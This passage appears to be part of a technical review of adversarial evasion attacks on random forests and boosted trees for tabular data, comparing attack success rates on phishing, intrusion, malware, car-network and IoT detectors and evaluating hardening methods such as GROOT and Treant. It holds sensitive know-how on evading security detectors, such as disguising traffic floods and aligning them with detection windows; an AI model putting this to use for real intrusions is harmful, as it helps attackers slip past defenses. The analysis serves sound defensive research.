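An attack published in 2020 was designed to evade random forests using only their decisions. In its tests, forests could be easier to evade than support vector machines (SVMs), even when several SVMs voted together. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack requires every feature and every tree's output to have only two possible values, and that its black-box version trains substitute models. With binary features, such as whether a word appears in an email, the attacker only has to choose which features to flip, not how far to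 move each one, which is much of the difficulty with numerical data.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a label-only attack for tables that mix numbers and categories. The attack ranks features by their SHAP values, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It then makes random changes, mostly to the highest-ranked features, and widens them until the label flips. A binary search moves the input back to the decision boundary, and a final stage moves features back towards their original values one at a time while the label stays wrong. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of inputs across models ranging from classical classifiers to systems built on large language models. Because it keeps widening the changes until the label flips, it should nearly always succeed eventually, so the success rate means little without the size of the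 changes.

### Three query attacks on four security datasets

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, concludes that researchers still do not clearly understand what makes gradient-free attacks effective under realistic constraints on tabular data. In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarev made one of the more direct comparisons, although their attacks could change every feature freely. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of four datasets. One describes phishing and legitimate websites, and the other three contain network traffic (encrypted in HIKARI-2021). On the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data, both models had 200 trees, with maximum depths of 12 for the forest and 6 for XGBoost. On the other two, both had 100 trees, with maximum depths of 8 and 5.

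The attacks ran at ten budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The robustness index, the average accuracy over these budgets, is lower for stronger attacks. Dividing the index by the accuracy without an attack and subtracting the result from 1 gives the average success rate. These are the indices for XGBoost:

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
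|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 48 | .981 | .980 | .653 | .362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 43 | .974 | .886 | .806 | .299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 10 | .998 | .973 | .516 | .460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 83 | .999 | .997 | .894 | .438 |

A low success rate may be due to a weak attack rather than a robust model. On HIKARI-2021, the average success rates were 0.2% for ZOO, 11% for HopSkipJump and 56% for Square Attack. Someone who ran only the first two could have wrongly concluded that the model was robust. The gap between ZOO and Square Attack was also consistent across runs, averaging between 53 and 58 percentage points on every dataset over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points.

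ZOO already had more queries than Square Attack, and Rajhans and Khawarev tested whether giving it even more would help. On the phishing data, increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 left the boosted model's index at .920 on a sample of 50 inputs. Probing all the features instead of 12% left it at .970. On UNSW-NB15, probing more features lowered the index from .964 to .852, still far above Square Attack's .299.

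They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the model's stepped surface. But neither test varied the probing distance $h$, which determines whether the two queries fall in different boxes. The tests show that more queries of the same kind help little, but not whether ZOO would work better with wider probes.

ZOO's perturbations moved inputs across the trees' thresholds, but seldom in directions that together changed the prediction. The perturbations considerably changed the boosted models' SHAP values, even where the predictions stayed the same. Like a tree's output, these values can change only when an input crosses a threshold.

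### The random forests in the same study

The random forests had these robustness indices under the same attacks:

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | .977 | .915 | .805 | .793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | .964 | .806 | .844 | .184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | .998 | .679 | .517 | .482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | .998 | .654 | .619 | .492 |

ZOO worked better on the forests than on the boosted models, and its average success rate on the forests ranged from 6% on phishing to 34% on HIKARI-2021. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this advantage to averaging, which makes a forest's surface smoother. But the forests also had deeper trees, which usually means more thresholds for the probes to cross, and the study does not separate the two explanations. Rajhans and Khawarev also suggest that ZOO does better with fewer features, since it was much stronger on NF-ToN-IoT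 than on phishing. However, ZOO did best on the HIKARI-2021 forest, and that dataset has the most features.

On UNSW-NB15, Square Attack had an average success rate of 81% and brought the forest's accuracy close to zero at budgets above .167. HopSkipJump's success rate was 12%, lower than ZOO's 16%. The order of those two is uncertain because the paper's text gives ZOO's index as .949, while its tables give .806 and .809.

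The phishing forest looks the most robust of the four, and HopSkipJump and Square Attack give nearly the same result on it. A second run of Square Attack gave .769 instead of .793, a larger difference than the one between the two attacks. Their agreement is still weak evidence of robustness, because both may have missed the same adversarial examples, and the study includes no exact solver or leaf search that could find them.

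The position of the thresholds may also explain part of the contrast with the boosted phishing model. The study describes the phishing features as having two or three possible values. A feature that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 is at least one standard deviation from either value. No attack in the study could cross it. But if the training software puts the threshold right next to one of the two values, a tiny change from that value is enough to cross it. Two models could then have very different indices even if neither is easier to fool with a real website.

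On NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, the index under Square Attack is close to one half for both kinds of model. Both samples contain equal numbers of benign and malicious records, so a model that puts every record in one class is right half the time. Square Attack may have flipped nearly all the records of one class and few of the other. The index does not show which class was flipped, and this matters because an intruder wants malicious traffic to pass as benign and gains little from the reverse.

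Under Square Attack, the forest had a higher index than the boosted model on three datasets and a lower one on UNSW-NB15. The differences on NF-ToN-IoT (.022) and HIKARI-2021 (.054) are small for a test on 300 inputs, so the study does not establish that either kind of model is generally more robust.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also shows how much the choice of attack matters. One of its attacks, CAPGD, relies entirely on gradients, so it could not run on a random forest. A broader attack, CAA, cut the forest's accuracy from 95.9% to 48.3% on the URL dataset, from 64.6% to 27.5% on LCLD and from 49.3% to 11.0% on WIDS.

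### Training a substitute

In a transfer attack, as *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) points out, only the borrowed model, or substitute, has to be differentiable, so the target can be a tree or a forest. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker collects a few inputs and asks the target to label them.
2. The attacker trains a differentiable model, such as a neural network, on those labels.
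3. The attacker uses the substitute's gradient to create new inputs, asks the target to label them too, and retrains the substitute. Repeating this several times improves the match.
4. The attacker runs FGSM or PGD on the substitute and submits the results to the target.

If every input produces one new input, the dataset doubles each round, so 100 inputs become 800 after three rounds. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, limited this growth by extending only a random selection of inputs in later rounds. Over ten rounds, this reduced the queries from 102,400 to 3,600.

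They also measured how well adversarial examples transfer between models trained on the same MNIST digits, without using the target's labels. A single decision tree was the easiest target, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples depending on the source model, and 87.42% of those computed on a logistic regression model. A neural network was the hardest target, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. The tree's rates are hard to interpret because the comparison has no random-noise baseline and the logistic regression examples allowed large pixel changes, up to a quarter of the range from black to white.

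These figures provide little information about random forests. The study's "ensemble" consists of five different kinds of model, only one of which is a tree. It misclassified up to 44.14% of the transferred examples.

Learning a decision tree's behavior from its labels was difficult. Neural-network substitutes agreed with the tree on only 49% to 63% of test digits, depending on the training method, compared with 77% to 89% for the other targets. Logistic regression substitutes agreed with the tree on 34% to 42%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that both kinds of substitute worked for every target they studied except decision trees.

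### Transfer to a malware-detecting forest

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, used a substitute model to attack a random forest. The forest had 200 trees up to 15 levels deep and classified programs as malicious or harmless from 30 features, with 88.2% accuracy. The substitute, a small neural network trained on the forest's labels, was right on only 74% of the test programs.

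Their published success rate is the share of all inputs that the forest gets wrong after the attack, including the 11.8% it already got wrong before. The last two columns of the table show these figures converted to the success rate used elsewhere, which excludes those original errors. Budgets are in standard deviations.

| Budget | FGSM, all errors | PGD, all errors | FGSM, success rate | PGD, success rate |
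|---|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| .05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 23.0% | 18.1% |
| .10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 38.1% | 27.7% |
| .15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% | 36.2% |
| .20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 46.4% | 37.9% |

Attacks built on an inaccurate substitute still fooled the forest on a large share of inputs at the higher budgets. Surprisingly, single-step FGSM succeeded more often than iterative PGD at every budget. Alevcan and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits its perturbations to the substitute.

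Part of the difference may come from perturbation size. PGD's perturbations were on average 21% smaller in L2, because PGD does not always move every feature by the full budget. PGD's perturbations at .10 are about the same L2 size as FGSM's at .075, and the error rates are 36.2% and 38.9%, much closer than at equal budgets. But PGD's perturbations at .20 are about the same size as FGSM's at .15, and the gap there is still almost eight percentage points.

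The evidence for overfitting is weaker than it looks. It relies on a transferability score, defined as the error rate on the forest divided by the error rate on the substitute. Dividing the forest's error rates by the published scores gives an error rate of about 66% on the substitute for both attacks at every budget, although according to the text this rate rises with the budget. The score therefore appears to be the forest's error rate divided by a constant, and adds no information about transfer.

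### Transfer to an intrusion-detecting forest

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Its random forest sorts network traffic into benign traffic and 11 kinds of attack. The adversarial examples come from a neural network that the paper calls convolutional, although it consists of six fully connected layers. At a budget of only .01 standard deviations, the forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% under FGSM and 26.9% under PGD. At larger budgets, it stayed between 26.6% and 28.0% under both attacks.

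The paper concludes that forests are brittle and recommends the network instead. However, the network still classified 95.5% of the same FGSM examples correctly, even though they were computed to fool it. At least 68% of the inputs must therefore have fooled the forest but not the network. This differs from transfer in the usual sense, where a mistake made by one model carries over to another.

A more likely explanation is that almost any small change would have disrupted this forest. Its 30 features include each network connection's identification number and timestamp. If the forest learned to recognize attacks partly by their timing, shifting the timestamp by a hundredth of a standard deviation could mislead it. Random noise of the same size would test this. The researchers did add random noise to the inputs, but they give no accuracy figures for it, so their results do not show whether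 the direction computed on the neural network mattered.

The accuracy after the attack is also close to 26.9%, the share of benign traffic in the test set. A forest that labeled everything benign would have about the same accuracy. That would be very useful to an intruder, but the overall accuracy is not enough to establish that it happened.

### Why a failed transfer does not show robustness

A transfer attack on a forest can fail because the examples made on the neural network were already weak. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that FGSM fails on many inputs that a network classifies with such high confidence that the loss is almost zero. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant before computing the gradient can help.

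Even a strong attack on the substitute can move an input in the wrong direction for the forest. Suppose a linear substitute for the three-tree forest predicts class 1 from about $x_1 = 4.8$ upward, with class 1 becoming slightly less likely as $x_2$ rises. From (3, 5), FGSM with a budget of 1 raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$, which gives (4, 4). Only tree A votes for class 1 there, so the transfer fails, although (4, 6) is within the same budget and would have worked. The transfer first succeeds at a budget of 1.8, where it reaches (4.8, 3.2) and trees A and C vote for class 1.

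This attack would make the forest seem to tolerate changes 80% larger than it really does. An attacker who could read the trees could avoid the substitute's errors by smoothing the forest itself, as Castiglione and colleagues do.

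## Studies on security and financial data, where not every change is possible

Most of the attacks so far treat each feature as a number that the attacker can set freely within the budget. In fraud and intrusion detection, the features describe something real, such as a loan, a network connection or a file, so many combinations of values are impossible. Several studies therefore allow only changes that keep the combination valid. Their success rates against random forests range from almost zero to almost 100%, partly because some studies restrict the attacker far more than others.

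### Changes that a norm allows and reality does not

A norm measures only the size of a change. Real data adds rules of other kinds:

- **Fixed features.** An attacker on a network controls what its own computer sends, but not how the victim's server replies.
- **One-way changes.** An attacker can add packets to a connection but cannot take back those already sent.
- **Whole numbers and categories.** A connection cannot contain 12.4 packets, and a loan applicant cannot be 30% homeowner.
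- **Formulas.** Some features follow from others.

A loan is an example of the last kind. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the formula that links the monthly installment $I$ to the amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the number of months $T$:

$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

A loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month has a monthly installment of 332.14 dollars over 36 months, or 222.44 dollars over 60 months. If an attack changes the term from 36 to 60 months and leaves the installment at 332.14 dollars, the forest's prediction may well change, but no real loan could have that combination of amount, rate, term and installment.

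Requiring a total to equal the sum of its parts can rule out every adversarial example. Suppose a forest of three trees labels a connection malicious if at least two trees vote that way.

- Tree A votes "malicious" if the total is at least 990 bytes.
- Tree B votes "malicious" if the attacker sent fewer than 290 bytes.
- Tree C votes "malicious" if the server replied with at least 600 bytes.

The attacker sends 300 bytes and the server replies with 700, for a total of 1,000. Trees A and C vote "malicious". Lowering the total to 989 removes tree A's vote, so an attack on the table of features succeeds with a change of about 1% in a single column. But the total must equal the sum of the bytes sent and received. Since the attacker can't change the server's reply, it has to send 289 bytes to get a total of 989, and then tree B votes "malicious" instead. The total is below 990 exactly when the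 attacker sends fewer than 290 bytes, so one of trees A and B always votes "malicious", as does tree C. No valid adversarial example exists at any distance, yet an exact solver without the sum rule would report a minimal perturbation of 11 bytes.

The shortcut for finding the nearest point of a box also no longer works under the rule, because it moves each feature separately. A box that satisfies every threshold can contain no valid record.

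Changing one feature of a real object often changes others. Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, note that editing the author's name in a PDF file also changes the file's size and the features that record the relative positions of other elements. As *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarizes it, a framework by Pierazzi and colleagues requires a realistic attack to use changes that are available to the attacker, preserve what the object does, survive preprocessing and look plausible. Success rates measured on a table of features overstate what the same attack could achieve with real objects. The July 2026 comparison by Rajhans and Khawarev enforced none of these requirements, and *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* does not guarantee that its changes correspond to real traffic.

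### A genetic search that includes the rules

One way to get valid examples is to run an ordinary attack and repair the result. Simonetto and colleagues tried this on neural networks by running PGD and then using a solver to find a valid record nearby. It never worked, because either the repaired record no longer fooled the network, as in the example of the 989 bytes, or the solver found no valid record within the budget.

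Their own attack, MoEvA2, includes the rules in the search. Each rule becomes a penalty that is zero when a record satisfies it. A rule that $a$ must equal $b$ becomes $|a-b|$, and a rule that $a$ must be at most $b$ becomes $\max(0, a-b)$. The record with the false total of 989 bytes has a penalty of 11. For a modified record $x'$, the attack tries to reduce three quantities at once:

$$h(x'), \qquad \|x'-x\|_2, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}_i(x')$$

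Here $h$ is the forest's score for the malicious class. The search begins with many copies of the original record, which satisfies every rule because it came from a real object. In each generation, it combines pairs of records, randomly changes some of the features the attacker controls, and favors records that no other record beats on all three quantities. The search needs the forest's scores and a list of rules, but no gradient.

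Simonetto and colleagues tested it on four random forests. In each case the attacker wanted a bad loan or malicious record to pass as a good one. The budgets were L2 distances, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | What the forest detects | Rules linking features | Records attacked | Success rate, ignoring the rules | Success rate, valid records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | loans that borrowers will not repay | 10 | 4,000 | 61.84% | 41.51% |
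| CTU-13 | traffic from hijacked computers (botnets) | 360 | 389 | 7.62% | 5.41% |
| Malware | malicious Windows programs | 7 | 1,308 | 100% | 39.30% |
| URL | phishing addresses | 14 | 1,129 | 32.06% | 31.89% |

The malware row shows that a few rules can matter a lot. For every program, the search found a valid record and a record that fooled the forest, but it found one that was both for only 39.30% of the programs. On the phishing addresses, the rules made almost no difference.

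For comparison, Simonetto and colleagues ran Papernot's single-tree attack in a version for forests that some of them had earlier helped develop. This version doesn't account for the rules, and it produced valid adversarial examples for 8.50% of the phishing addresses and none of the records in the other three datasets.

The low rate on CTU-13 is hard to interpret. The 360 rules explain little of it directly, since the rate is only 7.62% without them. The attacker also cannot change 324 of the 756 features, but MoEvA2 faced the same restriction against a neural network trained on the same data and fooled it on every record. The forest was evidently much harder for this attack to evade, perhaps because it is robust, or perhaps because its stepped score gives the search too little guidance.

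The success rate also depends on how long the search runs. Against the CTU-13 neural network, MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92% of records after 100 generations and on 99.48% after 500. The forest's 5.41% comes from 1,000 generations, but Simonetto and colleagues do not report whether the rate was still rising. They also did not run an exact solver, so 5.41% is a lower bound on the share of records that are vulnerable.

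LCLD is the only financial dataset here, and its forest is a weak model. It ranks a bad loan as riskier than a good one only 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many loans may therefore have scores close to the cutoff, where a small change is enough to flip the prediction. The neural network was about as accurate on LCLD, but MoEvA2 fooled it far more often than the forest, on 97.48% of loans.

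MoEvA2 changes a table of features, not an actual program or loan application. Its records are valid only in the sense that they satisfy the listed rules. A record can satisfy all seven rules for Windows programs without corresponding to any program that still runs and does harm.

### Random forests and isolation forests on network traffic

*Assessing Evasion Attacks on Tree-Based Machine Learning Models* (Koball, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on four kinds of tree model trained on traffic from internet-connected devices. One of them, the isolation forest, learns without labels. It splits the data at random and flags a record as anomalous if it takes only a few splits to separate that record from the rest.

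The study presents three attacks, one each for single trees, ensembles trained with labels, and isolation forests. The ensemble attack evades each tree separately and checks whether any resulting record fools the whole model. If none does, it continues from the record that best combines a small change with a large effect on the votes. Wang (2026), in *Securing Machine Learning*, gives the L2 sizes of the changes for 1,000 records in each direction.

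| Model | Anomaly passed off as normal: mean (median) | Normal record made to look anomalous: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | .0026 (.0004) | .0009 (.0006) |
| Random forest | .068 (.031) | .034 (.0008) |
| AdaBoost (boosted trees) | .0040 (.0006) | .0007 (.0007) |
| Isolation forest | 5.6 (2.0) | 6.6 (2.7) |

The changes that made an anomaly pass as normal were about 17 times as large for the random forest as for AdaBoost. This suggests that the forest was harder to fool, but the attack does not guarantee the smallest change, so it may have worked less well on the forest. The same doubt applies more strongly to the isolation forest, because the attack used on it was different.

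The distances also have no clear scale. If all 81 features ran from 0 to 1, no change could exceed 9, but the largest change for the isolation forest was 438. The published maximum for the random forest in the second direction (.0147) is smaller than the mean, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Wang gives no success rates and no rules for keeping the records valid. Many of the changes to records in the tests on supervised models are so small that rounding a packet count to a whole number could undo them.

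### Messages inside a car

The electronic units in a car exchange short messages (frames) over a shared network called the CAN bus. Each frame has an identifier, a length and up to eight bytes of data. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) trained detectors to recognize malicious frames in recordings from a real vehicle. They computed FGSM, BIM and PGD perturbations on a neural network and transferred them to the tree models.

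Their rules keep the identifier and length fixed and require every data byte to be a whole number from 0 to 255. They allow each byte to change by at most 1 or 5. These rules restrict the attacker less than they seem to, because the detectors use only the eight data bytes as features and the attacker can change all of them.

The table shows the share of malicious frames that the random forest missed.

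| Attack on the car | Before perturbation | FGSM or BIM | PGD, up to 1 per byte | PGD, up to 5 per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random messages | 0% | 0% | 13.4% | 33.0% |
| False speedometer reading | 2.8% | 0.2% | 29.8% | 52.8% |
| Reverse lights switched on | 1.7% | 1.7% | 39.3% | 92.7% |
| Reverse lights switched off | 43.8% | 44.8% | 84.1% | 99.7% |

Hossain and Moriano report these shares as success rates, although the shares include frames that the forest missed even without an attack. In the last row, leaving those frames out reduces the success rate of the smaller PGD attack from 84% to about 72%. The larger PGD attack still succeeds on about 93% of the frames that switch the lights on and 99% of those that switch them off. A single decision tree and a boosted model also missed more than 90% of both kinds of frame. Extra trees, a variant of the random forest that chooses its thresholds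 more randomly, missed 50% of the "on" frames but almost all of the "off" frames.

PGD's large effect is surprising because BIM had almost none, and the two differ mainly in PGD's random starting point. If the network's gradient was zero on these frames, FGSM and BIM would have left them unchanged, and PGD would have added little more than random noise. The success rates would then measure how easily noise disrupts the forest. The study has no random-noise baseline to test this.

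Its other figures complicate the explanation. The Matthews correlation measures accuracy, with 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. For frames that switch the lights on, it fell from .93 to about .2 under FGSM and BIM. But the published counts of missed attacks and false alarms hardly changed, and they imply a correlation of about .93. The two sets of figures may come from different perturbed frames.

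Even if a changed frame is valid, it may no longer work as an attack. Changing the bytes of a frame that forges a speedometer reading may change the displayed speed, and changing a command to the reverse lights may stop the command from working. Hossain and Moriano say they do not guarantee that the changed frames keep their meaning. They altered recorded data and did not send the frames to a car.

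### A detector that was robust to small changes but missed new attacks

The network-traffic detector tested by Zaro gave nearly the opposite result, since even an exact search found almost no adversarial examples.

Zaro first split the data at random, so nearly identical connections from one attack session could appear in both the training and the test data. This may have made the forest look better than it was. Zaro therefore repeated the experiment, training on the earliest 70% of the traffic and testing on the latest 30%. The forest detected 99.5% of the unmodified attacks and 98.5% under the strongest of three perturbation methods at budgets up to 0.2. The success rate was thus still only about 1%, although this test did not include the exact search.

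But an attacker can also use a new kind of attack instead of disguising a familiar one. Zaro tested this by leaving each of six attack families out of the training data in turn and measuring how much of its traffic the detectors recognized. On average, the random forest detected 76.2% of the traffic from the missing family, and the boosted model only 40.2%. Small perturbations of known attacks had revealed almost nothing of this weakness, so a success rate near zero for such perturbations does not rule out a much easier way to evade the detector.

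### Disguised floods in live traffic

The studies above changed stored data, whereas *AdIoTack*, by Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili, attacked a random forest while it was monitoring a network of real household devices, including cameras, switches and light bulbs. Every minute, the forest received 16 packet and byte counts for a device and predicted which device it was. The forest was trained only on normal traffic, and unusually low confidence in a prediction counted as a sign of an attack.

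The attacker made a device bounce a flood of traffic towards an outside victim. The flood had to stay large to do any damage, so the attacker, who could read the trees, looked for extra traffic that would restore the forest's confidence instead of looking for the smallest change. The extra packets amounted to 2% of the flood for one type of attack and 14% for another.

The rules came from how the network works. An Ethernet frame has at least 64 bytes, so ten packets take up at least 640 bytes, and no real traffic can fall in a box that requires more than nine packets and at most 100 bytes. The attacker could add traffic but not remove any, so a box was out of reach if the device had already sent more in the current minute than the box allowed.

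In detailed results for three devices, the forest recognized the undisguised floods. It missed the disguised ones in every minute of a test of about 22 minutes, except for one minute on one device when a network disruption lost some packets. The high success rate excludes three of the nine devices, on which no live attack was possible. A camera had already exceeded the limit on one kind of traffic, and technical features of the network prevented the attack on a light bulb and a smart speaker.

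Timing also mattered, because the forest processed traffic in one-minute windows. In a test on two devices, attacks aligned with these windows always succeeded. Shifting the attacks by half a minute cut the success rate on a motion sensor to 23% but left a media player about as vulnerable as before. A test on a table of features would not have revealed this effect of timing.

The forest was vulnerable partly because many of its boxes had no upper limit. A leaf that requires more than 100 packets also accepts 1,000 unless another test on the path sets a maximum. When Pashamokhtari and colleagues added limits taken from the normal traffic, the forest detected 92% of the disguised floods.

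Tree depth also mattered. As the maximum depth rose from 8 to 20, the number of boxes that the search found for one type of flood fell from 37 to zero, while the number of trees made little difference. Gerlach and colleagues found, though, that smaller perturbations were usually enough to fool deeper forests. Both results can be true because deeper trees create smaller boxes, which put more thresholds close to each input but leave less space for a large volume of traffic. The search did not revisit its earlier choices, so finding no suitable box does not prove that none existed.

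### Evasion of a deployed detector

Researchers have evaded at least one tree-based detector that was in public use. PDFrate, an online service, used a random forest of 1,000 trees to estimate how likely a PDF was to be malicious. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov modified 100 malicious files by adding content that PDF viewers ignore, which left the harmful part intact. They did not have the trained forest, but they knew many of its features. They could set about a sixth of the features freely and increase another sixth.

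With this limited knowledge, they reduced the median score from almost 100% to about 33%. When they also knew the type of classifier and had its training data, the median fell to about 28%. These figures are scores, not success rates, but with a cutoff of 50%, more than half of the files would have passed as harmless.

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (2016) randomly changed malicious PDF files and searched for versions that were still malicious but that the classifier accepted. It found such versions for all 500 files it tried against two classifiers, PDFrate and Hidost.

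Both were demonstrations by researchers, and none of the studies here documents criminals evading a deployed tree-based detector. Pashamokhtari and colleagues cite a report by the security company McAfee that a few malware families bypassed machine-learning engines in 2018, but do not say whether any of those engines used trees.

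## What happens to success rates when the trees are hardened

Small perturbations fool many forests, which could be due to the trees themselves or to how people usually train them. An ordinary training algorithm picks the thresholds that best separate the training examples, even if many examples lie right next to a threshold. Researchers have tried to correct this by choosing splits that still work under the worst attack, by adding adversarial examples to the training data, and by giving the trees separate features so that an attacker can affect only a minority of the trees.

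### How a worst-case split differs from an ordinary one

Suppose a tree has to separate four legitimate card payments from four fraudulent ones by amount alone. The legitimate payments are $100, $200, $300 and $600, and the fraudulent ones are $640, $660, $800 and $900. An attacker can change any amount by up to $50.

Training algorithms commonly score a split by its Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. For a group in which a share $p$ of the payments is fraudulent, the impurity is

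$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

A group's impurity is 0 if all its payments belong to one class and .5 if the two classes are equally common. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by size, and lower is better.

| Threshold | Score without attack | Score under the worst attack | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 dollars | 0 | .467 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
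| 450 dollars | .2 | .2 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

An ordinary algorithm sets the threshold at 620 dollars, which separates the classes perfectly. But the payments of 600, 640 and 660 dollars can cross that threshold, so the attack has a success rate of 37.5%. A worst-case algorithm sets the threshold at 450 dollars. The tree then misclassifies the legitimate payment of 600 dollars, but no payment is close enough to cross the threshold, so the success rate is zero.

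GROOT, the training method of Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, chooses the split with the lowest value of

$$\max_{0 \le k \le m} S(\ell + k,\; r + m - k)$$

$S$ is the ordinary score of a split, given the examples on its left and right. Each of the other letters is a pair of counts, one for each class. The attacker cannot move the examples in $\ell$ from the left or those in $r$ from the right. The attacker can put the examples in $m$ on either side, and puts $k$ of them on the left. In the worst case for a split at 620 dollars, the two movable fraudulent payments go on the left and the movable legitimate one goes on the right, so all three are on the wrong side.

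The score is worst when both sides contain the same mix of classes, because the split then separates nothing. GROOT uses this to calculate the attacker's best move without trying every combination. It then sends the movable examples to the side where the attack would put them, so the lower nodes also train on attacked data. Users can specify that only one class moves, or that a feature can only increase, which suits fraud and network data.

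An earlier method, robust trees, checks only four cases at each split: the attacker does nothing, moves every reachable example left, moves them all right, or swaps them all. In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues argue that moving only some of the examples can do more damage than any of these, and that a split that is safe when the algorithm chooses it can become unsafe as the tree grows.

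The Treant paper illustrates its training method with seven training examples, whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first split sends the first three to the left, and the attacker can push the example with target 0 to the right. With ordinary leaf values of −1 and 2, the total squared error is 2 without an attack and 5 with one. Leaf values of −1.5 and 1.6 lower the error under attack to 3.7. Splitting the right leaf again, into leaves worth 1 and 2, raises it to 3.75 despite looking like an improvement, because the attacker can now do more damage by leaving the example on the left. Treant restricts the new leaf values so that the attacker gains nothing by switching. It sets them to 1.5 and 2, which lowers the error to 3.

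*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes GROOT and Treant as the best-scoring methods that build a tree one split at a time. Treant is much slower because it runs an iterative solver for every split it considers.

### Worst-case splits in boosted trees

Zhang and colleagues ran LT-Attack and the exact integer program on ordinary boosted models and on ones trained with the robust-trees method. The table shows the average exact minimum L∞ perturbation, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

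| Dataset | Ordinary boosted trees | Robust boosted trees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | .222 | .401 | 1.8 |
| Diabetes | .056 | .112 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | .065 | .313 | 4.8 |
| ijcnn1 | .031 | .022 | 0.7 |
| MNIST | .014 | .270 | 19 |
| F-MNIST | .013 | .076 | 5.8 |
| Web spam | .0008 | .015 | 19 |
| Forest cover | .028 | .045 | 1.6 |
| HIGGS | .004 | .009 | 2 |

On MNIST, an attacker had to change pixels by about a quarter of the range from black to white to fool the robust models, compared with about a seventieth for the ordinary ones. The robust training used neither LT-Attack nor the integer program, and the solver proved that no smaller change would fool the models on the inputs it tested. The gain is therefore real for these boosted models, although the averages for ordinary and robust models cover different numbers of inputs.

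Hardening backfired on ijcnn1, where the minimum adversarial perturbation fell by almost a third. The exact L2 minimum also fell, from .043 to .025. Chandra and colleagues found that robust training barely reduced the largest glitch on some datasets, including ijcnn1.

On MNIST, training against an L∞ attacker also protected the trees against L2 changes, raising the exact L2 minimum from .043 to .670. Some of this protection is guaranteed, because an input that is safe against every L∞ change up to .27 is also safe against every L2 change up to .27.

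A weaker attack would have hidden most of the improvement. Sign-OPT's L∞ perturbations on MNIST averaged .195 for the ordinary model and .513 for the robust one, which suggests a 2.6-fold gain instead of a 19-fold one. The gain looked smaller because Sign-OPT greatly overstated the ordinary model's robustness.

### Worst-case splits in random forests

Hardening can help random forests just as much. In the MNIST tests by Cascioli and colleagues, the exact smallest change needed to fool a forest was, on average, more than 40 times as large for GROOT forests as for ordinary ones.

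In a broader 2025 comparison, Gerlach and colleagues tested eight training methods on six datasets. They tuned every method for both accuracy and adversarial accuracy, then used the integer program to check the test inputs at one L∞ budget per dataset. The table shows approximate success rates, converted from their median accuracies. The "robust" forests and boosted trees use the robust-trees idea. Robust Boost is the training method from *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, which minimizes an upper bound on the loss under attack.

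| Dataset | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Robust forest | Ordinary boosted trees | Robust Boost | Robust boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 87% | 1% | 4% | 96% | 0% | 45% |
| Malware prediction | 29% | 2% | 5% | 20% | 0% | 22% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 10% | 2% | 6% | 6% | 2% | 12% |
| Wine | 11% | 11% | 7% | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| German credit | 4% | 1% | 4% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
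| Adult income | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the fraud data, GROOT cut the attack success rate from 87% to 1%, and both forests classified 77% of the unmodified inputs correctly. The budget was only about .00015, so moving thresholds slightly away from common values may have been enough to cause the drop. The 87% is surprising because Gerlach and colleagues had chosen the budget to give a success rate of 10% against an ordinary forest. The ordinary forest in this comparison came from a separate tuning run, and its settings may have made it much more fragile.

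Gerlach and colleagues also warn that a model can become robust by mostly predicting the more common class. They suspect this happened with some of the ordinary boosted models on the fraud data. Robust Boost's accuracy on that data is 78% both with and without an attack, and a model that ignored its input would also have the same accuracy in both cases.

The ordinary forests were already hard to fool on the credit and income data, so hardening could improve them only slightly. Adding random noise to the training data was a poor substitute for worst-case splits. It lowered the attack success rate against forests from 10% to 4% on the radar data but raised it from 4% to 36% on German credit.

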